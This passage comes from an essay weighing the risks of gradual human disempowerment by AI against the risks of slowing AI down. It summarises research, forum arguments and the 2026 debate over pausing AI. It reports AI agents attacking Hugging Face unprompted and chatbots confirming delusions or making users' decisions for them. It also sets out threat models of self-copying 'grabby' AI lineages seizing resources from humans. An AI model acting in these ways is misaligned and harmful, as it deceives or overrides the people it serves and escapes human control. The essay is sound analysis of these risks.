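Competition is the most important of these reasons. Suppose two firms are the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10 percent a year. The other requires human managers to approve the AI's decisions, which slows its growth to 7 percent. After 25 years, the second firm has grown more than fivefold, but its share of their combined business has fallen from a half to about a third. After 50 years, its share is about a fifth.

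Investors may punish companies that overrule their AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes a company board that does this and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The law can add to the pressure to rely on AI, because employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, contribute to their social security and keep them safe, while few such rules apply to AI.

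Countries face a similar choice. A country that kept human officers in charge of every military decision might react more slowly than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people had the least say.

All this assumes that human control slows a firm's growth. If managers caught enough expensive mistakes, or customers paid extra to deal with people, the cautious firm might grow just as fast. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect slower growth, such as AI's speed and the ease of copying it, but they don't estimate how much slower. In the example, if human control slowed growth by half a percentage point a year, the cautious firm would have about 47 percent of the business after 25 years.

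### Why it is not enough for each AI to obey its operator

A retailer's AI might cut staff costs, a broadcaster's AI might keep people watching, and a ministry's AI might prevent unrest. Even if each does exactly what its operator intended, together they may leave people with less influence.

The retailer may even see that it would be better off if people in general had wages to spend. But its own employees buy only a tiny part of what it sells, so it saves money by replacing them whatever other firms do. If every firm reasons this way, they all lose customers. Better alignment between the retailer and its AI doesn't change this incentive, because the AI already serves the retailer's interests.

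If humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced aligned systems might help it deal with gradual disempowerment too. 80,000 Hours includes this among its reasons for doubting that the problem is pressing. Such systems could warn people early, work out a treaty that suits all sides and check that everyone keeps to it. But someone would have to ask for this help, and enough firms and governments would have to accept the result. A company that profits from the present arrangement could use equally good AI to argue against changing it.

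### Could people keep control through ownership and votes?

The strongest objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote. Shareholders don't need to work in a company to control it. If its AI reliably did what they wanted, they could live on the profits and decide what the company produced. Citizens who owned nothing could vote to tax those profits, and use AI advisers to check that the government kept its promises. Labour has never been the only source of human influence, and people might keep enough influence through ownership and votes.

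Kulveit and colleagues accept that income from capital or from the state could keep people well off, but argue that people could still have less say in economic decisions. They cite an essay by Millidge on the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that owning a lot of capital does not protect power when the economy is growing and changing quickly.

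The example supports only part of the reply, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. It shows that one group of owners can fall behind, but it doesn't show that humans as a whole can. Modern investors can also adapt more easily than landowners could, since a pension fund can buy shares in companies that build AI.

Humans as a whole would lose control only if owners stopped directing their companies, and competition gives them a reason to stop. Shareholders who insist on making the decisions themselves would be like the owners of the cautious firm above, who became more than five times richer while their share of the business fell. The smaller share wouldn't matter to owners who only want comfortable lives, but relative wealth matters to anyone who wants to buy scarce land, influence an election or defend a country, because they have to compete with others. The objection therefore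 depends on humans being able to direct AI with almost no competitive disadvantage, or agreeing that they will all accept the disadvantage.

Voters can make a government act for them only as long as it respects elections, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments do so partly because they need their citizens. How much this need matters is uncertain, as the example of Norway suggests. Ownership protects only the owners, and if they kept their influence while voters lost theirs, power would be concentrated in the owners' hands rather than lost by all humans.

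### Would people let this happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment, but none that slows it. Jedlička thinks a convincing scenario would have to include how people interpret what AI is doing to them, whom they blame and how they organise, because each of these could change the course of events.

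Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in the 1830s the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules to protect them from AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because countries will respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Communist Party in China can control how companies use AI.

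People might even react before the technology arrives. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of superhuman AI could similarly cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop AI development. If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment and acted on it, they could then prevent it from coming true.

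This is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose influence smoothly or everywhere at once, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He doesn't present his account as a predictive model. Resistance also depends on a need for people, which AI would reduce. The screenwriters could put pressure on studios because the studios needed them to write scripts. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up with the rest.

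### Could people lose the ability to take control back?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might lose the skills needed to reverse course. AI systems that compete for attention keep showing officials the most dramatic current crisis. An economist who forecasts financial crashes, for example, gets moved from one emergency to another and eventually leaves. Careful human judgement starts to look slow and expensive, so officials hand more decisions to AI and get less practice at making them. After some years, nobody is left who could challenge the AI's recommendations. Meanwhile, the systems keep pursuing the goals officials once gave them, even if people's values have changed.

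Sahoo puts the loss of skill into an equation:

Capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ × delegation − α, if the capacity goes unused)

Capacity is the ability of human institutions to question and change what AI recommends. Delegation is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. The values δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09 come from Sahoo's reading of research on outsourcing and on how people and organisations forget skills. At these values, officials who delegate everything and never use their own judgement lose 17 percent of their capacity each year, and half of it in less than four years.

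According to Sahoo, governments would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if rates of loss are lower and 8 to 12 if they are higher. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, together with minimum levels of attention for important problems, would delay that point to 25 to 35 years but not prevent it.

These dates deserve little weight. Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring or training people, so capacity can never rise. If governments keep delegating even a small fixed share of decisions, capacity must eventually fall below any threshold. Every set of rates therefore leads to a point of no return, so this result isn't the sign of robustness that Sahoo takes it to be. The figures in Sahoo's case study of US federal spending also imply a total budget of about $175 billion, when the real one runs to trillions. The mechanism is still plausible: people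 get worse at things they stop doing, and organisations may find it hard to justify paying for skills they rarely use.

### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs that people were handing their judgement over to AI. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and two also co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

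The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make important personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes a chatbot confirming a delusion, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations daily. Milder cases were more common. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

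The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. In 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since the study could detect harm only if users mentioned it in the same conversation.

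Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Consumer choice is one way people are supposed to keep companies in line. If people prefer chatbots that take over their decisions, competition for customers could encourage companies to build more of them.

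The study provides very little evidence about collective influence. Someone who lets a chatbot write her love letters has not lost any say over the economy or the state. Someone with accurate beliefs who lives by her own values would not count as disempowered by this measure, even in a country where no employer needs her and no politician listens to her. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the broader loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggest a possible link between the two, in which people working with AI outcompete those working without it but produce work that no longer reflects human values. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

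### Evidence from employment

The employment data relate more closely to the economic part of the argument. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, which processes wages for many US employers. Within each age group, it compares jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can't.

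Researchers found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. This gap had been widening since the researchers first reported it in 2025, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the decline was notable among software developers and customer service representatives, and other studies found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

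The 19 percent figure compares employment in two groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. For instance, if employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed jobs, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed jobs at about 89. Some of the people who would have filled those jobs may have found other work.

AI may not be the cause, or not the only one. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first results came out, although the researchers had controlled for other economic shocks. One rival explanation is remote work. Jobs that AI can do are often computer jobs, many of which can be done from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms with many remote staff might prefer to hire experienced people. This would reduce employment among the young in much the same occupations and leave older workers unaffected,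 even if AI played no part. It is less clear why remote work would still be widening the gap in 2026, unless it was still spreading or firms were slow to change how they hire. Comparing exposed jobs done in an office with exposed jobs done from home would help to separate the two explanations.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, this would show only that employers need fewer beginners in certain jobs, not that workers in general had lost bargaining power or that governments had become less attentive to them. Evidence for that would have to come from other measures. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking some of these, such as labour's share of national income, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. But a lack of beginners could matter later, because firms that hire few 22-year-olds now may have few experienced people in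 twenty years who can tell whether the AI is doing its job well.

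## Does a longer transition make that loss more or less likely?

Suppose AI ends up doing 95 percent of the work in two countries, after five years in one and fifty in the other. If people lose influence only because employers and governments stop needing them, both populations end up equally weak, though people in the slower country keep their influence for longer. In that case, the loss depends on how far automation goes, and a slower pace postpones gradual disempowerment without making it more likely.

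The supposed trade-off depends on the stronger claim that a long transition does damage that a short one with the same amount of automation would not. A long transition could instead do less damage, since people could use the extra time to protect themselves.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. How far automation goes probably matters most for whether people lose influence, while the time that has passed since then could matter more for whether they can recover it. A ministry that handed benefits decisions to AI last year could rehire the officials who used to make them, but after thirty years most of those officials would have retired or died.

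### What "gradual" means in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" in their paper's title to mean that the loss happens without a sudden break, not that it takes a long time. They set no minimum length and don't claim that a longer process is more dangerous. The loss they describe depends on how far automation has gone.

Earlier work on this loss describes very different timescales. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an erosion of human values might take a relatively long time. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, estimated in 2024 a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of this probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade.

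Where Kulveit and colleagues do discuss speed, they worry that change will come too fast. Companies may adopt AI faster than regulators can adjust. People took decades to recognise the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and AI could produce subtler versions before societies learn to resist them.

### How time could add to the risk

A society that uses AI for long enough may find it too hard to stop. Jedlička describes how societies get locked in to a technology, often because of sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with what others use more than because it is the best one available. American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and one became the standard largely because the Union won. A year after a tax office adopts AI, its staff may still remember the old procedures, but after twenty years of relying on AI, the office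 will have rewritten its procedures around it.

Dependence also creates political support for AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and businesses depend on it, and a long transition gives this bloc more years to grow. But he finds it equally plausible that people who lose their work or autonomy would form an opposing movement, which would have the same extra years to organise. Lock-in can also happen early, through decisions such as whether developers release their models openly, and a slower pace leaves more time to get these decisions right.

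The number of years matters more clearly for skills. Sahoo's equation for the loss of human judgement, for all its faults, expresses the loss per calendar year. At Sahoo's rates, officials who delegated everything would keep 69 percent of their capacity after two years and 6 percent after fifteen. The exact figures mean little, but people age and retire at the same rate however fast AI improves. Nearly everyone who used to do the work would still be around to explain how after a three-year transition, but hardly anyone would be after a forty-year one.

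Something similar may be true of values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly sceptical of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but its author also tries to construct the best case for it, in which many decades of competition and cultural change persuade people that AI systems are worthy successors to humanity, so they stop minding that they are losing control. He thinks such a large change is unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often happens as an older generation dies off, which he does not expect in this scenario. But in a fifty-year transition with ordinary lifespans, an older generation would die off, and children who had grown up with AI making most decisions might not object to it.

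Competition might also do more damage in a long transition, because it has more time to weed out cautious firms. The cautious firm in the earlier example took 25 years to fall from half of the business to a third. After five years it would still have had almost 47 percent. But this comparison assumes that competition doesn't speed up along with AI. If the transition took five years because everything happened five times as fast, the firms would grow by about 40 and 61 percent a year instead of 7 and 10, and the cautious one would again end with a third.

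A slow loss might also never provoke a revolt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people had already given up their authority. Suppose the share of important decisions that people make falls from 100 to 10 percent. A drop of 30 points a year over three years would be hard to miss, but if the share fell 3 points a year over thirty years, people might get used to each drop before the next.

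The history of the British monarchy suggests that a slow loss of power does not always go unnoticed. Replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit observed that kings once had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. A government department still collects the duties in the king's name, but he has almost no say over them. Another reader objected that the kings had noticed their power slipping away. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who refused. The process took centuries and had several obvious turning points, and the kings lost their power even though they noticed and resisted.

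Jedlička thinks resistance can start without one great event. A movement can spread quickly even if the grievance behind it grows slowly. People have already gone on hunger strike to stop AI development and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. A long transition would have smaller steps, but it would also give such movements more time to grow.

### Why Raemon expects even a smooth takeoff to end badly

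Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he guesses that even a smooth and fairly benign takeoff would lead to most biological humans dying out 10 to 80 years later. He calls 80 years very unrealistic and says he is not that confident in the argument.

Raemon assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligent systems are somewhat nice and that experiments on weaker systems give useful guidance about stronger ones. He also assumes that defensive technology stops any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and that the AI economy at first treats Earth as a protected zone. But in his scenario, governments can't agree to halt AI or control its development globally, and researchers never fully solve alignment, so nobody can safely use the most powerful systems to keep the others in check. Raemon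 doesn't believe the optimistic assumptions, but he grants them because he is arguing with people who think things would work out if they were true.

The rest of the argument relies on natural selection. AI systems can copy and modify themselves easily. At least one lineage will probably be "grabby", meaning it tries to spread and take resources as fast as it can, and its copies will inherit this tendency. If one system in a hundred doubles its numbers every year and the rest double every two years, the fast copiers will outnumber the rest within 14 years. At first this may harm nobody, because the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy. Once those run out, a lineage can grow only by taking resources from others, and humans would be too weak to defend theirs.

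So even if the first AI systems were nice, their successors would have to stay nice under this pressure. Raemon borrows an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present the Dream Time. For most of history, population growth used up any surplus and kept people poor. In the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so people can afford to look after weaker groups. Raemon expects grabby AI systems to use up the surplus again. He also points to European empires, whose rulers had ordinary human values and still took land from people who couldn't stop them.

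Raemon has seen no convincing way to avoid this outcome without a safeguard that he calls "pretty godlike". It would have to be strong enough to stop every grabby lineage permanently, and wise enough not to prevent good kinds of change. AI systems that still cared about human values could build it together, but only before selection produced generations that no longer cared. Raemon agrees with Hanson that this is an absurd amount of power and that many attempts to build it would lead to stagnation. The safeguard also looks a lot like the other risk, power concentration, because if a small group controlled the safeguard, nobody could ever remove that group from power.

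One reader replied that nobody had described a plausible good future with such a safeguard either. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have predicted trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and drastic steps to carry it out would probably have made things worse. The reader preferred to "muddle through" and deal with dangers already in sight, including centralised, authoritarian rule.

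Raemon accepted much of this. He gave his own examples of failed foresight, such as the cotton gin, which he said was meant to make slavery less bad but led to far more of it. He thought people might well muddle through until they worked out a lasting safeguard, and denied only that they would be safe without one. The reader had not claimed that muddling through was safe, or even that it would probably work, so they disagreed mainly about whether aiming for a safeguard now would do more good than harm.

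A different reader thought the pace hardly mattered, and that humans would no longer decide their future whether takeoff lasted 5 months, 5 years or 20 years. The reader still supported a halt, because each year of it would give people another year of life. On this view, slowing down only postpones the loss, but the delay is worth a lot.

Raemon's argument depends on how much AI systems have thought, copied themselves and changed, not on how many calendar years have passed, so it doesn't show that a longer transition is more dangerous. He expects events to move hundreds or thousands of times faster once superintelligence exists. An AI system running at a thousand times human speed would do as much in eleven days as one running at human speed would in thirty years. If governments kept the transition slow by holding AI below superhuman level, or by limiting the chips that copies need, the selection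 he describes would hardly have begun.

This way out depends on why the transition is slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. Offices and hospitals might change little for years, and outsiders would know little about what the laboratories had built. But superhuman systems would already exist, and if they could copy themselves freely, Raemon's process could begin while daily life still looked normal.

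### How time could lower the risk

People can respond better to a danger that they have watched develop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may recognise a coup or an AI takeover only when it is too late to stop it, but could study gradual disempowerment as it emerged. They would have help from millions of AI systems that think more than 100 times as fast as humans. It concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. That is too confident if lock-in is a real danger, because people may be less able to reverse the problem by the time they understand it well.

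*Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues arguments about AI risk, includes the common argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. Some of this work is hard to hurry, since a legislature can't learn from a law's failures until the law has been in force for a while. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the related point that a slower takeoff lets safety researchers do more of their work in sequence, with each step building on the last. But time helps only if people use it, and emissions kept rising for most of the decades in which governments have known about climate change.

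Extra years can bring both greater dependence on AI and better preparation. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a future in which AI doesn't fully automate AI research until 2045. By then AI would probably have been deeply integrated into the economy for a while, but people working on AI safety would also have had 20 more years to understand the problem and gather resources. Part of that benefit comes from the transition starting later, not from it lasting longer, so not all of it counts in favour of a longer transition.

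People may also be able to bargain for protections while others still need their work. Governments built schools because they needed people's work, and that need also gave them a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where even autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped both countries become democracies after two generations. It seems to follow that people should use their bargaining power before it disappears, though Kulveit and colleagues don't argue this.

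A slower transition would give people more chances to do this, even if their bargaining power depended only on how much of the work AI did. Suppose they start to see the need when AI does 20 percent of the work, and can bargain effectively until it does 80 percent. If AI gets from 20 to 80 percent in three years, a country that votes every four years may not hold an election in that time, and a union with three-year contracts negotiates once. If it takes 24 years, the country holds six elections and the union negotiates eight times.

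An employer or government that makes a promise because it needs people has less reason to keep it once it no longer needs them. Protections won early would therefore have to rest on something other than labour, which rules out the right to strike. Shares in AI companies might still be valuable, but Kulveit notes in his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property rights depend on the state enforcing them.

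People might also fail to bargain in time. In the simplified model in which wages rise before they collapse, workers earn the most shortly before they lose their bargaining power, when they may see little reason to protest. A longer transition could prolong the period of high wages without making anyone more alert to what follows. The argument for bargaining therefore depends on people acting on a forecast that their own experience gives them little reason to believe.

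### Is the problem slowness or competition?

If competition removes people from decisions, it could do so in a fast transition as well as a slow one. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes both slow and fast stories of failure among many actors. It recommends focusing on processes that tend to continue whoever carries out each step, rather than on speed. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will probably get there whoever leads the way. Likewise, one firm's refusal to replace its managers with AI changes little if a rival replaces its own.

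In a three-year transition with many competitors, firms and governments would have the same reasons to replace people as in a thirty-year one. The shorter transition has the advantage that people would keep most of their skills. But new laws might take effect only after the changes they were meant to prevent, and unions might get only one chance to negotiate. People could lose just as much influence, with less opportunity to stop it.

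Some of the arguments against a long transition are about its length. Over a longer period, people retire, generations replace one another, and the same total change arrives in smaller yearly steps. This would happen even with a single government and no rival companies. The pressure to remove human oversight and the selection that Raemon describes come from competition instead. Lock-in comes partly from both, since habits take time to form and firms also keep using AI because their competitors do.

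Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on arguments about competition, which are better developed than the arguments about time. Several of the arguments about time also assume that people use the extra years badly. A longer transition with the same number of competitors therefore seems more likely to postpone disempowerment and give people more chances to prevent it than to make it worse. That could change if the transition lasted for generations, or if slowing down brought in more competitors.

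## Can a slow transition concentrate power too?

Slowing down could also leave the world with fewer competitors, or with only one. If the transition would otherwise be fast, somebody has to hold developers back, and anyone who can do that to every company and country has a great deal of power. Even if nobody had to enforce the slow pace, a few people could come to dominate over a long transition if the owners of AI kept getting richer and everyone else lost track of what those owners were doing.

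### Who has to hold back whom

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote his March 2026 essay in his own name. His biggest worry about capability restraint is that it might concentrate power, though he doesn't think every form of restraint would.

A company that pauses alone gains no power over anyone. Whether it leaves the race or uses up a lead it already has, its rivals carry on, so the pause adds little time. But a company may have to race ahead to get a lead worth using up, and that race can concentrate power.

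A national regulator can make all the AI companies in a country wait without taking over any of them. Each company submits evidence that its next system is safe, and the regulator approves or rejects it. The companies keep their trade secrets and go on competing. Carlsmith compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. He is partly answering the policy writer Dean Ball, whom he reads as suggesting that restraint must centralise AI, because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Under such a regulator, several companies could still build it. The regulator would have the power to block a technology, but governments already have that power over medicines and nuclear plants.

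Far more power changes hands if governments merge all developers into a single international project, or if one country becomes strong enough to make the others stop. Carlsmith cites a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. In both plans, restraint depends on one side first becoming dominant.

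Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have described a form of restraint that needs no dominant country, in which rival states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that went too far. Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, because it would fail if one side learned to protect its data centres.

### Why an international regulator is hard to run

An international version of the aviation regulator would not need a dominant country. But Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to run even if the United States and China both wanted it to work.

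Suppose an American company applies for permission to train its next model. To judge whether the model will be safe, the inspectors may need to know how the company plans to train it, and those methods are among the country's most valuable secrets. Some of the inspectors come from China or might secretly work for it. The US government would have to assume that anything the inspectors learned would soon reach Chinese developers. If China also had a hidden AI project, every safety review would help that project and shorten how long the pause could last.

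A national regulator can hire people with no ties to the companies it reviews, but the United States and China have no equally neutral party to review their systems. The two countries could share their secrets, but then the leading country would give up its lead in algorithms, and the separate programmes would start to look like a single project. They could agree to stop with no procedure for approving further work, but then neither could resume even when it was safe. Or one country could approve its own systems and forbid everyone else's, which would give it control over both the rules and the AI. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checks might let inspectors verify safety without learning the secrets, but he doesn't know of a method that solves the problem.

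### How soon a hidden project could catch up

Computing power, or compute, is fairly easy to monitor. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to see, and they let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A hidden project with less compute than a paused leader would catch up after:

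Months to catch up = h × log₂(1/s)

Here h is the number of months in which the required compute halves, and s is the hidden project's share of the leader's compute. A project with 10 percent of the compute needs the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings. At eight months each, that is a little over two years. A project with 1 percent needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. Ho and colleagues were uncertain about the rate and gave a range of 5 to 14 months, which changes the results a good deal:

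| Required compute halves every | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Forethought's 2025 figure, a threefold fall each year, means halving every seven and a half months, which gives almost the same answer as the 2024 estimate. Progress may have sped up since then. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He gave no new halving time, and Epoch AI's index showed no such jump. But if algorithms were improving twice as fast, the two hidden projects would catch up in about 13 and 27 months.

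The calculation could also overestimate a hidden project's speed. It assumes the project would improve its algorithms as quickly as the whole field did when thousands of researchers had plenty of compute for experiments. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause that left researchers with less compute. A hidden project would also have nobody to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They can now train on the outputs of American models and use techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

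### Why longer pauses need more surveillance

As algorithms improve, a government that wants to keep AI below a given capability has to keep lowering the amount of compute it allows. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to build today. If the requirement halves every eight months, about 1,600 chips would be enough after four years and three after ten. Inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but three chips in a single machine would be much harder to find. Algorithms may not keep improving for that long, but a government that relied on this would be taking a large risk.

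Governments would therefore eventually have to restrict research as well as chips. To be sure that no small team anywhere was working on a better algorithm, they might have to monitor what researchers wrote, what programs they ran and whom they talked to, including in other countries. Carlsmith says such surveillance quickly becomes "extremely scary in itself", even if AI does the monitoring while protecting people's privacy. It might also fail. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

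Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but that progress in algorithms might make pauses of several decades impossible. The danger of power concentration therefore depends on the length of the pause. Governments could probably enforce a two-year pause by counting chips and inspecting data centres. A thirty-year pause might need an agency that could watch much of the world's computer science, and whoever controlled it could use its powers against political opponents.

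Domestic enforcement is easier because governments already ban some research, such as work on biological weapons, and the threat of prosecution deters most people. Countries that don't trust each other would need the most intrusive surveillance of each other.

### Could restraint protect checks and balances?

A fast transition can concentrate power too, as in the coup scenarios. Carlsmith points out that a slower pace would give countries more time to bring AI into the army and the civil service in ways that preserve checks and balances. Even governments that don't believe AI could escape human control might join an agreement to stop a rival from seizing military supremacy.

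But Carlsmith also warns that extra time may help safety research more reliably than it helps politics. Researchers will probably know at least as much at the end of a pause as at the start, but power can become more concentrated in the meantime. During a two-year pause, the company with the best model could sign up most of the large customers and lobby for rules that suited it. It is also harder to tell when a society is ready for more powerful AI than when a model has passed a safety test. Carlsmith doesn't try to estimate the overall effect.

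### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument about who gains from a slowdown became practical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. He was worried by faster progress and by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day.

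Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He added that a coordinated plan would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His critics objected that if the leaders kept their advantage, everyone else would stay behind.

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports several of these objections. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that in an industry-wide freeze the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, warned that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder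 of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few companies that already had the most compute, money and customers.

Bellamy's institute and Cohere compete with the leading companies, so they have an interest in opposing a freeze, while the leaders may benefit from one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

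### Whom would the rules slow down?

A slowdown preserves the leaders' advantage only if it also holds back the followers. If everyone stops for a year, a company that was six months behind will still be six months behind, and the leader will have had the better product for another year. If only the leader stops, the follower can catch up in six months. Bellamy described the first case, but Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei left companies and governments to work out the limits, though, and limits that the leading companies agreed among themselves could easily suit those companies best.

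Amodei had already answered the more general charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. The full post, reprinted in the newsletter The Code, gives the example of California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies entirely. Amodei also argued that fair institutions can spread power, and that courts, though they may seem elitist, protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

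Exemptions protect small companies only if the threshold is high enough to leave them out. In October, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks warned that this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups.

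He may be right about the threshold, because compute gets cheaper and ordinary companies train larger models every year. But raising it would make the safety problem worse. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer will be able to match a model that now takes 10²⁵ calculations with a tenth as many in a little over two years, and the law will not cover the new model. To keep restraining the same capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold, which would bring even more small companies under the law.

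On 30 November, Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted the US Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A follower could gain up to three months on the leader with each generation if the wait applied only to the strongest models, but the gap would stay about the same if it applied to everyone.

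Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he says that big companies can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an audit costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, but a startup with $20 million spends 50%. Exempting the startup would avoid this cost, but according to the article, safety advocates also worry about small models because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

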